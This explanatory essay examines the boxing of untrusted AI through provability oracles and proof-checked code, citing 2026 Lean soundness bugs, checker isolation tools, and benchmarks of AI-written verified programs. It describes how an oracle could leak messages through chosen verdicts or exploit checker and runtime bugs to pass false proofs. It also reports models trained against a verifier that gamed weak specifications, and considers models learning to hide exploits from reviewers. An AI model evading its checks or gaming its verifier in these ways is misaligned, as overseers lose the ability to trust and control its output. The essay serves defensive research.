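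The box only controls how information gets out, so its users still need a good test for the answer. In Christiano's ambitious main example, the AI would design a new AI that was certifiably friendly, meaning that a computer could verify that it would behave well. Yudkowsky commented that people were very unlikely to become able to certify an AI designed by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly one themselves. The proofs he had in mind would show that an AI would keep its programmers' good intentions as it modified itself, which is easier than finding good intentions in a stranger's program. Christiano agreed that the test was the weak point of the scheme, and added that even stating formally what "friendly" means might be as hard as the original problem.

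A proof checker is a much better test to put in the box, because mathematicians already know how to define a valid proof. If the users decrypt only the verdict, the system is a provability oracle in a stronger container. If they also decrypt the proof, the AI can still influence them through its choice of proof.

### Whether the verdicts would be useful

Bob accepts in the conversation that a provability oracle could put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but he calls it useless because it would do little to protect the world from dangerous AI. He says most of the work at MIRI goes into thinking of the theorems, and researchers there rarely know exactly which theorem they want without also knowing whether it is true. That situation had never lasted longer than about a week, so the oracle would put their field perhaps a week or a month ahead.

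Alice then suggests letting the oracle propose theorems, such as one about an AI that can safely build its successors. Bob replies that this would give the oracle a rich output channel again. Even if the theorem is true, the proposed design might contain some trick that lets the oracle take over. At the start of the conversation, Bob similarly argues that an oracle that can write the code for an AI that acts in the world is as useful as that AI and no easier to build safely.

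In a 2022 essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky extended the argument to every kind of output. He was concerned with *pivotal acts*, actions decisive enough to end the danger from hostile AI. An output that achieved one would act through the physical world and society, which people only partly understand. It would also draw on facts that the AI knows and people don't; otherwise people could have come up with it themselves. He concluded that no output can both save the world and be simple enough for people to check before they use it.

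Christiano rejected this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought checking work was much easier than producing it in nearly every field of research and development. He also denied that any single act has to be pivotal. He thought AI systems could suggest ideas for making AI safe, find problems with them and propose changes long before they were capable enough to be catastrophically dangerous, and that many modest contributions could add up. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* tentatively attributes most of the difference between his outlook and its author's to his belief that checking is easy.

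Even if Christiano is right about research in general, his argument does little to defend the provability oracle. A researcher has to read an AI's idea to evaluate it, so the AI would again be sending text to a person. Most research ideas also can't be expressed as theorems. The oracle would provide only the gains that come from learning that a particular statement is provable.

Software may offer more such gains than Bob's example from MIRI suggests. The logistics firm might want to know whether a route planner its own programmers wrote can ever send two robots to the same place at once. It can state that this never happens as a theorem about the code. If the oracle supplies a valid proof, the firm can rely on the verdict without anyone reading the proof. The firm would still have to describe the robots and the planner accurately, but it would not have to come up with an original mathematical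 idea. Many such verdicts could make existing software considerably more reliable, although that falls well short of a pivotal act.

### What AI mathematics showed in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were producing enough mathematics to test these positions. Ken Ono, founding mathematician of the company Axiom, said in Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) that in some cases Axiom's system had solved an open research problem with a complete, machine-checked proof in about a day. In August, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), all ten came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

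A much larger release followed on October 6, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had tested the model on roughly 4,000 problems and that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

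If mathematicians had posed the theorems themselves and seen only the verdicts, some of the verdicts would still have been very valuable. The release included a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which holds that certain problems are hard to solve even approximately. Computer scientists have proved many theorems of the form "if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, then this problem has no good fast approximation". A reliable verdict of 1 would establish many of those conclusions, even if nobody ever saw the proof.

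For other results, a verdict alone would leave out the most useful part. Later in October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that no algorithm can solve a certain standard logic problem much faster than exponential time. A verdict would tell programmers that faster algorithms exist without giving them one. They could try to recover a program by asking about one bit at a time, but many programs would probably qualify, and the oracle could choose among them by not answering some of the questions.

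Mathematicians would also lose the methods. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that OpenAI's disproof in May of a conjecture by Paul Erdős had already inspired further work, which presumably used the argument as well as the news that the conjecture was false. Ono also said that Axiom wanted to pair its Lean proofs with proofs that people can read. But the October manuscripts varied widely in how useful they were to readers. One mathematician told Infobae's sources that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him, and another reported that a colleague couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. Readers of papers like these may get little more than the verdict even when they have the full text.

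Some of the questions in the release lend some support to Yudkowsky's claim that choosing the theorem is the hard part. According to Infobae, several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them, because they were so specific or ran against what experts believed. They suspected that the model had posed these questions itself, and OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, a provability oracle would have missed those results, but not the ones on the famous conjectures, which people had posed long before.

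A verdict-only rule would also have kept out some mistakes. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A correct checker would have rejected the faulty argument, but it would also have output 0 for every result without a formal proof, and most of the October results had none.

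The releases suggest that a provability oracle could be useful to mathematicians, as Bob conceded. They provide much less evidence about whether it could help make AI safe. Mint describes the manuscripts as covering fields such as algebra, geometry, number theory and logic, where people have spent centuries learning to state precise questions. Christiano's case for gradual gains depends on either similarly precise questions about AI or readers who can safely study the AI's ideas in full.

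A series of verdicts can carry a message, as any series of short answers can. An oracle that could prove the main theorem in each of the 372 groups could send up to 372 bits by choosing which ones to confirm, which is just enough for the 46-byte agent loop.

A verdict on a proof is useful only if it comes from a checker that outsiders can trust. In late October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Outsiders received about one bit of information, as they would from a provability oracle, but it came from the company itself.

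The second case is the proof that OpenAI published in September for the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. It came with a Lean proof, but a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, but a different one. This mismatch would not matter for a provability oracle, because it produces no paper. Its users would depend entirely on the formal statement they gave the checker, and if that statement differed from the question they meant to ask, an output of 1 would answer the wrong question.

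## How far proof checkers can be trusted against AI-written proofs

A provability oracle is only as reliable as its checker. If the oracle finds a fault in the checker, it can get a 1 for a false statement. *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the official Lean Language Reference, separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It counts any AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed as malicious.

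### What a verdict depends on

Suppose the checker accepts a proof that the logistics firm's route planner never sends two robots to the same place at once. The firm first has to trust that the formal statement matches what it intended. If the definition of "place" covers only the shelves, the robots may still collide in the aisles. Lean also lets programmers define their own notation, so a statement in an untrusted file may not mean what it appears to mean.

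A proof also depends on *axioms*, statements it uses without proving them. The oracle could declare "the planner never causes collisions" as an axiom and then prove it in one line. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, and its manual describes three standard ones as harmless. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) estimated that each additional axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

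The firm has to trust the kernel too, but not the rest of Lean. People usually write Lean proofs with *tactics*, programs that work out the detailed steps. As the Lean Language Reference explains, each tactic must produce a full proof for the kernel to check, so a faulty tactic can't by itself make a false theorem pass.

The kernel in turn relies on other software and on hardware, including a library for arithmetic on large numbers, the runtime (which manages memory), the operating system and the processor. A fault in any of them could make a correctly written kernel give the wrong result.

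### How one false proof proves everything

Suppose a fault lets the oracle prove some statement P, even though "not P" is also provable. From P, the oracle can derive "P or Q" for any statement Q. Since "not P" rules out the first option, Q follows, so the oracle can prove any statement it chooses. Lean has a statement called False, which should have no proof, and a proof of False would likewise let the oracle prove every other statement. A fault that lets the kernel accept a proof of False is called a *soundness bug*.

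A soundness bug in an obscure part of the kernel can therefore affect a theorem about warehouse robots. The oracle could use the bug to prove both that the robots never collide and that they do. The firm would notice if it received a 1 for both statements, but the oracle can submit only the proof that suits it.

The bug would also remove the protection that unique solutions gave. Only one load from the firm's four crates weighs exactly 15 tonnes, so a sound checker prevents the oracle from steering the firm to a different load. With a proof of False, the oracle could get a 1 at every step towards loading all four crates. The firm would catch this by adding up the weights, which come to 23 tonnes, but it has no such quick check for a theorem about everything a planner might do.

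### The bugs of 2026

In December 2025, Rute wrote that AI systems had rarely exploited Lean's quirks to make a bad proof look convincing. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, guided by experts, found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. Finding none in Lean turned out to be weak evidence that it was sound, because people and AI systems found several soundness bugs there over the summer. The table lists some of the faults that Lean's developers fixed.

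| Fix released | Fault | How it came to light | What would have caught a false proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A missing check on one kind of definition | Patrick Hulin found it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Checking the proof outside the process that built it |
| 28 July | A missing check on some recursive data types | An AI-assisted "disproof" of a famous conjecture | An up-to-date copy of nanoda, a separate checker |
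| 21 August | A shortcut that reused the results of earlier comparisons | OpenAI's internal models found it | nanoda |
| 21 August | A faulty test of whether an expression is a proposition | The release notes do not say who found it first | Probably lean4lean, another checker, but not nanoda |
| 21 August | A memory fault in the runtime | The release notes do not say | nanoda, which does not use that runtime |

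According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the first bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had more direct ways to get an invalid proof accepted.

The second bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI help. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later.

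The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in the programming language Rust. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug in the old version made it wrongly accept the expression that the proof put there. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and a fix had come out, a week before anyone reported Lean's. According to de Moura's postmortem, Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda report. Another Lean developer, Joachim Breitner, suggested that both bugs surfaced then because models had become strong enough to find them.

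The developers then examined the kernel more closely. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists twelve changes to the kernel and related code. Five fix soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth fixes a possible one. The update of 21 August fixed two more soundness bugs in the kernel, so the developers released fixes for at least seven within a month. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent built two different exploits for the comparison shortcut.

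The same update dealt with faults below the kernel. The memory fault affected machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, and an attacker could have extended it into a proof of False. A proof, which the kernel should only read as data, could have corrupted the kernel's memory, much like the malicious image file described earlier. Someone testing lean-zip, a verified compression library, found a separate memory bug in Lean's runtime. The developers also began requiring a newer version of the arithmetic library because older versions could give wrong results in rare cases.

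The most recent of these releases, from 14 September, fixes three soundness issues that developers found through adversarial testing with AI (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.34.0*, 2026). Some or all of them may be the August bugs, since Lean's full releases often repeat fixes from earlier updates.

Some of the soundness bugs came from making the kernel faster. *Lean4Lean*, a paper about the checker of the same name, says that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history. For Lean 4, the developers added features to the kernel, including fast arithmetic, nested data types and a direct way to extract a field from a record. The Collatz disproof exploited the handling of nested data types, and the bug that nanoda shared in August let a proof extract a field it should not have been able to.

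Other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs, as Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, points out in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* He says he would not be surprised by another in Isabelle. The number of bugs found also depends on how hard people look, so the 2026 counts don't show which systems are safer.

### A false proof that the kernel did not cause

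In September, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Its researchers had found a fault in Lean while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method. A function that extracts part of a text gave one result under Lean's logical definition and a different one when compiled. This contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem.

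This bug was outside Lean's kernel. Lean allows a proof to use the result of running compiled code, which can be much faster than having the kernel do the calculation. Anyone who accepts such a proof also has to trust the compiler. Lean records each use as an extra axiom, so a user who accepted only the three standard axioms would have rejected this proof, but the editor still showed the usual check marks beside it. A Lean programmer proposed a fix for part of the problem about 90 minutes after the report, and another fixed the rest five days later.

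### Checking a proof in isolation

A Lean proof file can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file. These programs can change how Lean interprets later lines, or read and alter files on the user's computer. The firm asked only for a proof to avoid running the oracle's code, but it may run that code anyway if it opens the proof in the ordinary way.

Lean's manual recommends a tool called Comparator for proofs from untrusted sources, including "unaligned AI". It works in four steps:

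1. The user writes the theorem in a separate file, called the challenge.
2. Comparator builds the oracle's proof inside a sandbox and exports the result as plain data.
3. Outside the sandbox, one or more checkers read the data and test every step, without running any of the oracle's code.
4. Comparator confirms that the proved theorem is the one in the challenge.

This would have stopped the bug of 22 July, and the oracle can't use misleading notation to substitute a different theorem. But bugs in how the kernel reads a proof can survive the export. Two of the five soundness bugs listed on 10 August could get past Comparator when it used only Lean's own kernel. The user also has to trust the sandbox, Comparator's code and the challenge. If the firm itself defined "place" wrongly, the mistake would pass every check.

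### When a second checker helps

If two checkers each wrongly accept one flawed proof in a thousand, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept about one in a million, which is a good reason to use two against accidental mistakes. That estimate doesn't apply to an oracle that searches for faults in the checkers, because it doesn't submit flawed proofs at random and needs to find only one that both accept.

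Separate bugs in the two checkers are not always enough to get a false proof past both, since each checker may reject the proof that exploits the other's bug. The bugs are easiest to combine when one checker skips part of a proof entirely, as Lean's kernel did in July, because the attacker can put anything in that part, including whatever the other checker wrongly accepts. In the July case, having two checkers made the attack harder, and updating both would have stopped it. But an AI may be able to exploit a bug before an update is available.

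Shared faults are harder to deal with. Suppose an oracle has a 10% chance of finding a usable bug in each checker, and can always combine two bugs. If the chances are independent, it fools both checkers 1% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that the checkers share a fault the oracle can find, its overall chance rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. Adding a third checker with the same shared fault would lower this only to about 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the firm should care more about how different its checkers are than about how many it has.

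Checkers can share bugs when programmers copy code from one to another. Lean4lean had the July bug because its code for these data types was ported from the official kernel. Another checker, sonanoda, is derived from nanoda, according to *Checker "sonanoda"* on Lean Kernel Arena, a site that runs many checkers on the same valid and invalid proofs. Sonanoda rejected all 49 invalid proofs in the tests, but it may have inherited bugs that the tests don't cover.

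Independently written checkers can still share faults. Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent implementation in a different language, both accepted one of the false proofs in August. Two programmers can misunderstand the same rule, especially if they treat the official kernel's behaviour as the definition of correctness.

A checker can also be designed to trust less of the exported file. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes one, written from scratch, that recomputes some of the information the file supplies. The checker gave no wrong verdicts on the tests but declined to decide five of them. When proofs come from an untrusted oracle, declining a valid proof is much less dangerous than accepting an invalid one.

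### Checkers with their own proofs

Programmers can also prove that a checker is correct. Lean4lean is written in Lean, so they can prove theorems about its code. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports proofs of correctness for parts of the kernel, and the work had already uncovered one soundness bug. But the project had not finished verifying its handling of nested data types, where the July bug was.

Even a complete proof would need assumptions from outside Lean, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Earlier work cited in *Lean4Lean* showed that Lean's logic is consistent if ZF with the axiom of choice remains consistent after adding any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that the usual axioms can't prove they exist. That result covers only the rules of the logic, so a separate proof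 has to show that the checker's code follows them.

Candle, a checker that Kumar helped write, goes further. It is a version of HOL Light, a proof assistant with a simpler logic than Lean's. Its programmers proved that Candle accepts only theorems that follow from that logic, and extended the proof to the machine code that the processor runs. They checked the proof in another proof assistant, HOL4, so users still rely on HOL4 and on an accurate description of the processor. But HOL4 only had to check a proof that people had written in good faith, which is much easier than withstanding an AI that is looking for a fault in the checker.

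Candle can't read Lean proofs directly. The logistics firm could ask its oracle for a HOL Light proof instead, but it would have to restate its theorem and give up Lean's large mathematical library. As a compromise, Breitner is working on a tool for Lean that rebuilds complicated data types from simpler ones. The tool caught both of the OpenAI agent's exploits in August.

### A bet on human and AI review

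Two specialists have bet $256 on whether a false proof will soon survive careful review. A researcher in formal methods and security wins if someone posts a flawed AI-generated Lean proof within a year. The proof must pass Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine it, and the flaw must go undiscovered for at least 48 hours. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement. His opponent writes and reviews Lean code at the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematical library. The loser will pay a charity of the winner's choice.

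The researcher expects AI companies to train models heavily on theorem proving, because a checker can score their work automatically. Such training often teaches models to cheat, and a proof that exploits the checker gets the same reward as a real one. If reviewers also help decide the reward, training could favour models that hide their exploits well. He adds that the exploited fault could even be in the physics of a memory chip, where few reviewers would think to look.

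His opponent agrees that more bugs will turn up and that AI systems will exploit them. But he thinks reviewers will quickly notice the exploits, because they can safely examine an exported proof with many different tools, and a trick that gets past one tool often looks odd in another. For example, the faulty definition in the Collatz disproof produces an error when written out as ordinary Lean code. People and AI systems that reviewed that disproof easily found the cheat.

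That example may be weak evidence about very long proofs. Trail of Bits says that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean, far more than two reviewers could read in 48 hours. The Lean programmer concedes that a small exploit in a huge proof would be much harder to find, and says that his analysis gives little attention to misleading statements. The researcher seems to have the stronger case on those two points.

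With the provability oracle, the firm also loses much of the defence that the Lean programmer relies on, because nobody may look at the proofs in case they contain a message. The firm could automate some of his tests inside the box, such as writing out every definition as ordinary code, and reject any proof that fails one. But it would have to choose those tests in advance, whereas a reviewer who notices something odd can think of a new test.

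## Code delivered with a proof that it meets a specification

A provability oracle outputs only one digit, so it can't give the logistics firm its warehouse software. A proof checker can also screen larger outputs, including whole programs. The firm writes a formal specification for a program, and the oracle produces the program with a proof that it meets the specification. The program leaves the box only if the checker accepts the proof. The proof can stay inside, so nobody has to read it.

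### The protocol on a small example

The firm's statement has two parts. The *precondition*, P, is what the program may assume about its inputs, and the *postcondition*, Q, is what must be true when it finishes. Together with the program, C, they form a *Hoare triple*, {P} C {Q}, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare. The triple means that if P is true before C runs, Q is true once C has finished.

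Suppose the firm packs 12 boxes to a pallet. Given n boxes, it wants the number of full pallets, q, and the number of boxes left over, r. The precondition is n ≥ 0. The postcondition is n = 12q + r and 0 ≤ r < 12. The oracle returns this program:

```
q := 0
r := n
while r ≥ 12:
  r := r − 12
  q := q + 1
```

With 40 boxes, the loop runs three times and leaves q = 3 and r = 4. Trials like this cannot cover every n, so the proof uses a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. The invariant here is "n = 12q + r and r ≥ 0".

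1. Before the loop, q is 0 and r is n, so 12q + r = n. The precondition gives r ≥ 0.
2. If the invariant is true and r ≥ 12, the loop makes another pass. The new r is r − 12, which is at least 0, and 12(q + 1) + (r − 12) = 12q + r = n. The invariant is still true.
3. The loop ends only when r < 12. Combined with the invariant, that is the postcondition.
4. Each pass lowers r by 12 and r never drops below 0, so the loop does end.

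The oracle had to find the invariant, but the checker only has to test each step of the proof. A Hoare triple in its usual form constrains a program's result only if the program finishes, so a program that loops forever satisfies every postcondition. The firm should therefore also demand a proof that the program terminates.

The proof is correct, but the specification doesn't stop the program from changing n. A program that sets n, q and r all to 0 also satisfies the postcondition, whatever the size of the order. To prevent this, the firm can call the original number of boxes N, which the program cannot alter, and require N = 12q + r instead. The oracle's program still passes, because it never changes n.

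The oracle could write a message in the program's comments or variable names, so the firm should delete the comments and rename the variables before anyone reads the code.

### From proof-carrying code to formal confinement

George Necula introduced *proof-carrying code* in 1997 for computers that have to run programs from sources they don't trust. The host, such as an operating system kernel, publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only the memory assigned to it. The host scans the program and produces a logical formula that, if true, guarantees that the program follows the policy. The supplier sends a proof of that formula. The host checks the proof once and can then run the program at full speed without monitoring it. If someone alters the program in transit, the host rejects it unless the proof is still valid for the altered version, in which case that version also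 follows the policy.

The Linux verifier has to find the reason each program is safe, whereas Necula's scheme leaves that work to the supplier, who is more likely to know the reason. But his policies mostly listed things a program must not do, so a program could follow them and still pack the pallets wrongly.

Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, in *Vision Paper*, apply the idea to code that language models suggest to programmers. The company running the model supplies the proof because it has the large computers, and the programmer's machine checks it. Their method generates preconditions automatically so that programmers don't have to write formal logic. Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal was more ambitious because AI systems would write whole programs on request.

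Quinn Dougherty, a researcher in formal methods for AI security, built a small working version and called it *formal confinement*. It treats the exchange as a restricted case of Yampolskiy's confinement problem. A person supplies the precondition and postcondition. The AI writes a program in imp, a toy language for whole-number calculations like the pallet program, and proves in Lean that the program satisfies them. Imp has no instructions for opening a file or using a network, so Dougherty says the prototype meets Lampson's rules for confinement with almost no extra work. According to notes from a talk, *Toronto AI Safety Meetup* (2025), the prototype didn't work well with the frontier models of the time.

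### What a proof costs

Dougherty measures the extra work as *verification burden*, the effort of proving a program correct divided by the effort of writing it. If a model uses 100 tokens to write a program and 1,000 to prove it correct, the burden is 10. In the prototype, the burden ranged from 1.5 to 4.2. Human projects have similar ratios. The proofs for seL4, a verified operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years and the code about four, a burden of five. *CSLib* (2026), which describes one verified system with about 480,000 lines of specification and proof, says such costs are hard to justify in most commercial settings.

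The prototype's figures come from toy programs and may not hold for larger ones. Dougherty expects the burden to vary by a factor of up to ten within one area of application and up to a hundred between areas. The ratio of proof lines to code lines, a cruder measure, also varies a lot. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) gives a common range of 3 to 10 lines of proof per line of code in published projects. In a test of whole repositories described below, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 typically wrote 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof, a ratio of about 17 to one.

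Who has to write the proofs matters for security because overseers of an untrusted AI usually assume that they have less computing power than it does. If they had to write the proofs themselves, they would need more resources to check the AI's code than the AI needed to write it. In formal confinement, the AI has to produce the proof, and the overseers check it with a program that can run on a laptop. The logistics firm still has to write the specifications and pay the oracle's computing bill.

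### How much programming survives

*Vericoding* means having an AI write code from a formal specification, along with a proof that the code meets it. The name contrasts with "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want in ordinary language and accept whatever seems to work. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 specifications in three languages and tests nine models on most of them. One Lean task is to write a function that adds two binary numbers, each stored as a list of digits. The specification requires that the result contain only zeros and ones, and that its value equal the sum of the inputs' values.

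| Language | Who supplies the steps of the proof | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | An automatic solver, with hints from the model | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | An automatic solver, with hints from the model | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | The model | GPT-5, 17.9% | 27% |

People usually quote the results in the last column, but the column before it is more relevant to a firm with one oracle. Verus was probably harder than Dafny partly because its proofs must deal with numbers that overflow their fixed size. Bursuc and colleagues suspected that models had mostly learned to use Lean to prove mathematical theorems rather than facts about code.

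The Lean results went out of date within months. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, reran 423 of the Lean tasks. Under much the same procedure, with five attempts and no reasoning before the answer, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, hardly more than GPT-5's 22.5% on the same tasks. When Yao let it reason, see its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library, it solved 60.3% within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within 50. On 62 tasks involving arithmetic with very large numbers, the extra calls raised its score from 19.4% to 87.1%. Ten calls per task cost about $65 for the whole set, or 15 cents a task, on favourable assumptions about how the provider charges for repeated text.

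The 95% isn't directly comparable to the 27%, because Yao left out several groups of tasks whose specifications seemed less reliable. But the higher figure shows that the earlier procedure missed most of what such models could do. Results on Verina, a set of 189 tasks in Yao's selection, also depend on the method. *P³* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 59.3% of them with ordinary Lean tools and 72.0% when it planned the program and the proof together.

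A program that passes these tests can still be too slow to use. *P³* notes that agents sometimes met a specification with an algorithm whose running time grew exponentially, since the specification did not rule this out. One remedy is to ask for a faster program and a proof that it always gives the same results as the slow one. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents produced improvements of this kind for 156 of the 189 Verina programs.

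Warehouse software is much larger than one function. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents 43 tasks built from real repositories, with 2,705 specifications in total. The agent has to write all the functions in a repository and prove every specification, because the code might violate any that is left unproved. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting and with 90 minutes per repository, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight.

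If the firm released only fully proved code, it would have received no code for the other 16 repositories. Nine of the 16 still had more than ten unproved specifications, which typically depended on the same few invariants that the agent had not found. In almost all the completed repositories, the agent had built a library of small theorems that it used in several proofs.

In five cases an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. A firm might well accept the lost efficiency. A more serious gap for the warehouse is that Vero mostly leaves out software that handles many things happening at once, as a program for a fleet of robots must.

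Results with production code have been more modest. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translated cryptographic Rust programs into Lean and used AI to help verify them. One AI system completed the proofs of two theorems about the bounds on a function's result. People still had to write the specifications and find the loop invariants. Two theorems are very little evidence about what AI can do, and models have improved since. Users must also trust the translation, because the proof is about the Lean version while the computer runs the Rust. Other researchers had found differences between the two for some patterns of code, which Klaus and colleagues avoided.

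### Proofs of too little

Programs can pass verification at a high rate because their specifications require almost nothing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method for generating programs through Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs on a standard set of Python tasks, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny had verified properties such as termination, but not that the answers were right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification.

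They then tested their own system, which always requires such a reference. Between 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests, depending on the set of tasks. AI also writes the specifications in that system. On 687 programming problems, with ten attempts at each, 7.8% of attempts succeeded from start to finish. The gap between that figure and Yao's 95% is partly due to different languages and harder problems, so it can't be attributed entirely to the difficulty of writing specifications. But it is a reason to be cautious about claims that AI can do the whole job.

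People write weak specifications as well. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from another language. Stating a hard problem precisely can take experts a long time. Tan recalls that a team of mathematicians once needed a month to translate the statement of one theorem into Lean, before anyone proved it.

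Gaps in a specification become more dangerous when models are trained against the verifier. Tan trained models to write Dafny programs and rewarded them whenever the verifier accepted the result. The acceptance rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. When Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let models revise their programs in response to the verifier, the rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The exploitation required no hostile intent, because a program that sets every variable to zero is easier to find and prove than one that packs pallets, and it earned the same reward.

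The firm can look for holes in a specification before giving it to the oracle. Vempaty and colleagues describe one way to do this, which is to run the postcondition on answers known to be wrong. For 40 boxes, the firm could try q = 0 and r = 40. The postcondition should reject this answer, but would accept it if the firm had forgotten to require r < 12. The check would miss the hole that let a program change n, unless a tester thought to change n too. In Vero, agents can also submit a proof that a specification is impossible to meet or that the reference program violates it. This exposed several errors that careful human review had missed, though it cannot show that a specification captures what people wanted.

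### Testing a verified compression library

The lean-zip library mentioned earlier shows how verified code stands up to a determined search for faults. Ten AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved theorems about the new version. AI Engineer (2026), summarising a conference talk, reports that the work took about a week and 32,000 lines of proof. One of the main theorems guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gibibyte (2³⁰ bytes), at any compression level, gives back exactly the original. The theorem does not specify what the compressed file contains.

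*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to find faults in a program verified in Lean. A programmer removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then asked a Claude agent to look for faults. The agent relied mainly on *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs and watching for crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totalling 105,823,818 runs, and also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against zlib. It found no memory faults in the verified code and two faults outside it.

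The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. But the computer's whole numbers stop at 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then start again from zero. A request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes therefore made the runtime reserve only 23, and the program could then write far past the end of that space. A 156-byte ZIP file that falsely listed an enormous amount of compressed data was enough to trigger this.

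The other fault was in lean-zip's own ZIP archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. It tried to reserve as much memory as the size recorded in the file, without checking that size, so a tiny file could crash the program. An ordinary unzip program first compares the recorded size with the file's actual size. Similarly, researchers who heavily tested CompCert, a verified C compiler, in 2011 found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

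This is good evidence that verification works where people apply it, but the theorem about compression explains only part of the result. The theorem doesn't cover memory. Lean itself prevents many memory faults in any program written in it, and fuzzers mostly detect crashes rather than wrong answers. The test also involved code whose authors were trying to make it work. A hostile oracle could look for a fault in the runtime and write a program that triggers it, with a valid proof, because the proof assumes the runtime is correct. The firm would have to worry about this as well as bugs in the kernel that checks the proof.

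### Whether a specification can describe the world

According to Dougherty, a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification captures what people need from the world. It also doesn't cover side channels. He therefore regards verified code as one of several imperfect layers of defence. He would use verification mainly for *pure functions*, which compute a result from their inputs and do nothing else. He has given up on proving that a neural network itself behaves well, since even proofs about toy networks have required too many resources. He also expects that an AI optimizing hard enough would find flaws in any formal statement of human values, and even in most mechanical engineering specifications.

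Much of the warehouse software fits within these limits. For example, a function that takes a list of orders and returns a list of shelf numbers is pure. Sending a robot to the shelf has side effects, but the firm could leave that to separate software that it has verified itself, like the typed interface that Moon and Varshney proved safe.

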